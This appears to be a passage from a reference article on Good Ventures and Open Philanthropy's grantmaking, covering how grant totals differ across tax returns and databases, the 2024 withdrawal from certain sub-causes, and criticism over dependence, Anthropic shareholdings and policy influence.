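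The database normally gives the full value of an award, so the matching entries should add up to about $50.5 million, not $26.7 million, or to more if the foundation made earlier payments. Dates are little help because the return lists none for grants to public charities such as RAND.

The return lists all nine amounts as "general support", which normally means the recipient can choose how to use the money. The label doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy made the grants with AI, biosecurity or something else in mind. The focus area and title in the database are better evidence of Open Philanthropy's purpose, though neither legally restricts how RAND spends the money.

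#### Sherlock Biosciences

The return lists Sherlock Biosciences as both a grant recipient and an investment. The foundation awarded the company $17.5 million in January 2019 to develop a prototype of its diagnostic technology, and paid $10 million that month and $7.5 million in April 2020. Sherlock spent all of the money and filed four reports, the last in November 2022. The foundation paid Sherlock no grant money in the year to June 2023, so the award appears only in the monitoring list.

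Separately, the foundation owned Sherlock stock worth $27.1 million in June 2023. The return doesn't give the purchase date or price. The stock's value can't meaningfully be added to the grant, because the foundation gave the grant money away but still owned the stock. The old database also covered impact investments, so any entry for the stock would need to be kept separate from the grant. That entry would probably show the amount invested, which could be very different from $27.1 million.

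### Why the totals differ

Large sums can fall in different years depending on how grants are dated. A total by award date would put the whole $5.5 million Metaculus grant in 2022, while the foundation's returns split it evenly between the fiscal years ending June 2022 and June 2023. Figures can also differ within one return. The return for the year ending June 2023 listed $134.7 million in grants approved for future payment, but its balance sheet showed $188.2 million in grants payable.

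The database also includes grants recommended by GiveWell, whose staff chose the recipients. In December 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $11.5 million for No Lean Season, a programme of the charity Evidence Action. According to the entry, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Evidence Action*, Open Philanthropy followed GiveWell's advice on how to divide money among top charities. GiveWell (2021) also included grants awarded by Good Ventures in its own list, so adding the two organisations' totals would count some money twice.

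Few of these grants appear on the foundation's return for the year to June 2023. It lists no payments to the Against Malaria Foundation, Malaria Consortium, Helen Keller International or New Incentives, the charities that run GiveWell's four top programmes. Any money they received from the couple that year must have come through another payer, most likely a donor-advised fund. The foundation did pay IRD Global $1.0 million to plan a tuberculosis trial. The database also lists that grant under GiveWell's recommendations, so the grants in that category do not all come from the same payer.

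In a third count, the OECD reports that Good Ventures Foundation gave $203.4 million for development in 2024, including $155.5 million for health and population programmes. This figure covers a calendar year, so it is not directly comparable with a tax return for a year that ends in June.

It may also include money that the foundation did not pay itself. The OECD reports that the 2024 figure was 36.5% lower than the 2023 figure in real terms, which implies more than $300 million for development in 2023. The foundation paid about $321 million in grants for all causes in the year to June 2023 and about $358 million in the following year. Much of the $321 million went to AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and US universities. The foundation's own grants are therefore unlikely to explain the whole development figure, and the OECD probably attributes some grants from the couple's donor-advised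 fund to the foundation.

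## Criticism of the arrangement and the replies to it

Good Ventures provides so much of the funding in some fields that a grantee can lose half its budget when the foundation's donors change their priorities. Most of the criticism starts from this dependence, and the best-documented case is a decision the foundation made in 2024.

### The 2024 withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", meaning narrow topics within its larger programmes, and by default stop expanding into new causes. It said the cuts made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that its leaders needed time to engage with each topic and that rapid growth had stretched them too thin. Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision and said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. It had already told the grantees,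 and it apologised to them.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, also apologised to them for the "negative surprise" and for not anticipating it better. He called reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety.

Neither organisation published a list of the topics, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a discussion thread from November 2024. The list that grantees and outsiders pieced together included the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, "digital minds" (whether AI systems could matter morally), and support for the "rationality community", which grew up around LessWrong, a web forum about clear thinking and AI risk.

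Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, reported in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* that the funding it lost from Open Philanthropy had made up about half its budget, at $2 million a year. That was about 0.6% of what Good Ventures Foundation paid in grants in the year to June 2024. The announced 5% ceiling would be about $18 million on the foundation's grants alone, and more if it included the couple's donor-advised fund. The known losses are below that ceiling, but outsiders can't calculate the total without a full list.

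The funding did not end immediately. Wild Animal Initiative's grant ran until June 2026, two years after the announcement. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* (2024) records a $200,000 "exit grant" to another group in the field. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, then made a non-binding commitment to support the affected animal welfare grantees through 2026.

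| Grantee | Reliance on Open Philanthropy | Replacement by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About half its budget | About $1 million planned for the second half of 2026 |
| New York University programme | Not stated | About $200,000 a year for 18 months |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90% of its funding | Navigation Fund support through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Much of its recent work on invertebrates | Support for insect work through 2026, but no secure funding for other invertebrate projects |

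Even with the new money, Wild Animal Initiative expected to cut its grants to academic researchers by 50–80%. It aimed to manage without either large funder by the end of 2027.

### Reputation and "bandwidth"

Oliver Habryka, the best-known critic of the decision, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. He knows many of the people involved, but he has a stake in the argument because Lightcone lost its funding. In his late-2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he wrote that most past funders could no longer support the group, for reasons mostly unrelated to its cost-effectiveness. Lightcone needed about $3 million for the next year and had about $200,000 in the bank.

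Habryka set out his explanation in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He believes that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, in his account, even a good project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

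Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes a more specific claim by Habryka. Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would not fund an organisation that did almost any rationality community building, even if this was a small part of its work and there was a strong case for the rest. Such a rule goes further than stopping funding for a sub-cause, because a funder that does that can still pay for a grantee's other projects.

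In an online discussion of the 2024 announcement, Moskovitz had already objected to the emphasis on reputation. A listener collected his replies in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. Moskovitz said "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because energy, attention, stress and political influence were also limited, more so than money. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had rejected particular misreadings but confirmed the broad outline.

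The two accounts overlap. When criticism of a grant hurts the donors' reputation, they spend time and attention defending it, which Moskovitz wanted to avoid. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney. Many locals blamed the couple for backing Boudin, but according to Moskovitz the only link was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported him. The suspicion was understandable, given Karnofsky's 2017 remark that Open Philanthropy might support such candidates.

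Habryka and Moskovitz differ mainly over motive, which cannot be determined from tax returns and grant lists. Habryka says Moskovitz is protecting his image, while Moskovitz says he feels responsible for whatever his money supports and no longer wants to pay for work he does not believe in.

The records are more useful for judging who decides which grants to fund. Payers almost never turn down a grant that Coefficient Giving has conditionally approved. This might be because the donors defer to its staff, but it might also be because staff have little reason to take a proposal that far if they know Good Ventures will not fund the topic.

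Moskovitz argued that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control. He said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, or to enlarge it and dilute his vote. The LLC's board has since shrunk, which raised his and Tuna's share of the seats to half.

Open Philanthropy has made more progress in finding other donors. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* explained that Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending needed for its founders to give away their wealth in their lifetimes, which left Open Philanthropy room to advise others. Habryka estimated in late 2024 that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. He put Good Ventures' grants at about $600 million a year, and Coefficient Giving later reported more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. On those figures, Good Ventures' share was at most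 about 86%. Some of the gap arises because Habryka's estimate left out money that the other donors would have given anyway.

Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. Berger announced that it would again consider, case by case, work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. He did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationality community.

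### AI shares and AI safety grants

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2023 the foundation held more than $1 billion in shares of listed technology companies central to AI. Critics worry that people who profit from AI companies also fund many of the groups that scrutinise those companies.

The size of the Anthropic stake is uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* estimates it at 0.8–2.5% of the company, or $4.8–14.9 billion at a valuation of $595 billion, which it dates to March 2026. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported a funding round in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. At that valuation, the same percentages would be worth $3.0–9.5 billion. Even the lowest of these figures is about five times the $580 million that Open Philanthropy had sent to AI safety by November 2025.

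Longterm Wiki also reports that the couple moved $500 million of the stake into a "nonprofit vehicle" in November 2025. The site compiles information from elsewhere, so the amount, the recipient and the terms remain unconfirmed. The choice of recipient would determine how much outsiders could learn:

| Possible recipient | What the public would see |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | The donor and amount, on a return likely to appear around May 2027 |
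| A donor-advised fund | Only the host charity's combined totals |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors | The charity's total contributions, but not the donor's name |
| Coefficient Giving Action Fund | The same, and the donor would get no tax deduction |

The couple had a tax reason to avoid the foundation. Anthropic was not yet listed, and a donor who gives unlisted shares to a private foundation can generally deduct only what the shares originally cost, whereas a gift to a public charity, including one that hosts a donor-advised fund, can qualify for a deduction at market value.

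A transfer to any of these bodies would stop the couple from profiting personally on the shares, but a conflict of interest would remain because the charity's budget would depend on Anthropic's share price, and the same people might still help decide which of Anthropic's critics to fund. Most of the stake would also have stayed outside the vehicle on any of the estimates above.

The most direct accusation comes from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. According to Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, she said that Coefficient Giving would not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". In a statement in the same article, Coefficient Giving described its work with donors other than Good Ventures but did not address her charge.

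Personal ties add to the suspicion. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He has since left the boards of Coefficient Giving's LLC and research body.

In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handles AI governance and policy, wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and that grantees regularly backed policies that nearly all of those companies opposed. This makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy was shielding the industry as a whole, but it does not rule out that it favoured Anthropic over its rivals or avoided groups that want to stop development altogether.

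The grants database can't be used to settle the matter because it leaves out rejected proposals. Muehlhauser also wrote that most outside guesses about why Open Philanthropy had turned someone down were wrong, but an applicant who receives no reasons can't check this.

Some grantees have their own rules about whose money they accept. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter in practice. The stated rule does not clearly cover an outside investor such as Moskovitz. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have published no policy on donations from those companies' employees.

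Coefficient Giving's broader answer is that AI safety needs more funders. It has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money in the field and has asked others to "correct our blind spots". But the most likely new donors include Anthropic's staff, and the company's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Their donations would make grantees less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but would make more of the field's funding depend on Anthropic's shares.

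UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* reports that some members of Congress also object to the tax treatment of gifts of AI stock planned by the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI. A donor of listed shares can deduct their full value and avoid tax on the gain. The complaint does not name Good Ventures, but the foundation's sales in the year to June 2023 show how large the tax saving can be. It owed about $25 million in tax on its $1.78 billion gain from listed securities. An individual taxed at the top federal rate of 23.8% would have owed about $424 million on the same gain.

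### Influence on policy

In 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He later reported that RAND, another large grantee, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics feared that one donor's concern with catastrophe would draw attention away from more immediate problems, such as discrimination by automated systems, and lead to rules that favoured the largest companies.

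In a 2024 account that addresses much of this criticism, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies. He said they funded people and organisations to develop their own policy ideas, and that these grantees often disagreed with one another. He added that nearly all the US work was nonpartisan or bipartisan and that Horizon fellows regularly dealt with Republicans.

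This answers the charge that Open Philanthropy dictates policies to its grantees, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about influence, because a funder can also shape policy by choosing which experts to train and which institutions to enlarge. The records can add little here. For example, the foundation's return lists the RAND payments only as "general support", which doesn't show whether the money was connected to the executive order.

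Muehlhauser also pointed out that AI was a minority of Open Philanthropy's work. A Fortune profile reproduced by Longterm Wiki puts the couple's giving at more than $4 billion, about seven times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by late 2025.

Other critics think the funding favours the political left. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided policy groups that were even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser called this an exaggeration but confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself a suitable funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said that his team recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka replied that other donors rejected most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, and that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups.

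Participants in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* tried to test the claim against the grants. One cited a 2021 grant to a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union and three grants for immigration work to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots. These show that Open Philanthropy had funded groups outside the left. But the 2021 grant was made before Good Ventures changed course, so it isn't evidence of Open Philanthropy's practice afterwards, and none of the four grants was for AI policy.

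Another participant gave the list of 2024 grants to an AI model and concluded that it contained no clear counterexample. This is weak evidence, because the model appeared to treat animal advocacy and global health as left-leaning, and Open Philanthropy sometimes left politically contentious grants out of its database. Berger's October 2025 announcement that Good Ventures was "now open" to a wider range of right-of-centre AI work is stronger evidence. It implies that Good Ventures had previously been closed to some of that work, as Muehlhauser had said, but it does not support the broader claim that Open Philanthropy avoided the right altogether.

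### How much the funder explains

Good Ventures says it is committed to "sharing what we're learning with others". Pollock thought the 2024 announcement fell well short of that, with "almost nothing of substance" in it. Without a list of the affected topics, other donors could not see which gaps to fill, and grantees could not always tell whether their losses were part of the withdrawal. Leaf, an education group, reported in the 2024 thread that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community building aimed at school-age students. It is unclear whether Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy made that choice.

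Moskovitz defended the lack of detail. In a reply quoted in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he wrote that additional information gave critics more to attack, and concluded, "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." Karnofsky had made a similar argument in 2016. This is a fair reason not to explain individual refusals, some of which could embarrass the applicants. It is a less convincing reason for not publishing a list of excluded topics, which could have been a few lines long and would have saved applicants from preparing proposals that had no chance.

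Open Philanthropy has been more forthcoming about some of its own mistakes. The lessons-learned section of *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) includes an entry on Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that became a conference venue with the help of a grant from the organization. Critics had attacked the purchase as extravagant, and Berger publicly regretted the grant.

The Navigation Fund, another funder, also did not publish a list of the animal charities it had rescued. Wild Animal Initiative believed that at least one of them feared bad publicity if the fund named it. It suggested that outsiders could work out roughly which charities these were by looking through Open Philanthropy's published grants for 2023.
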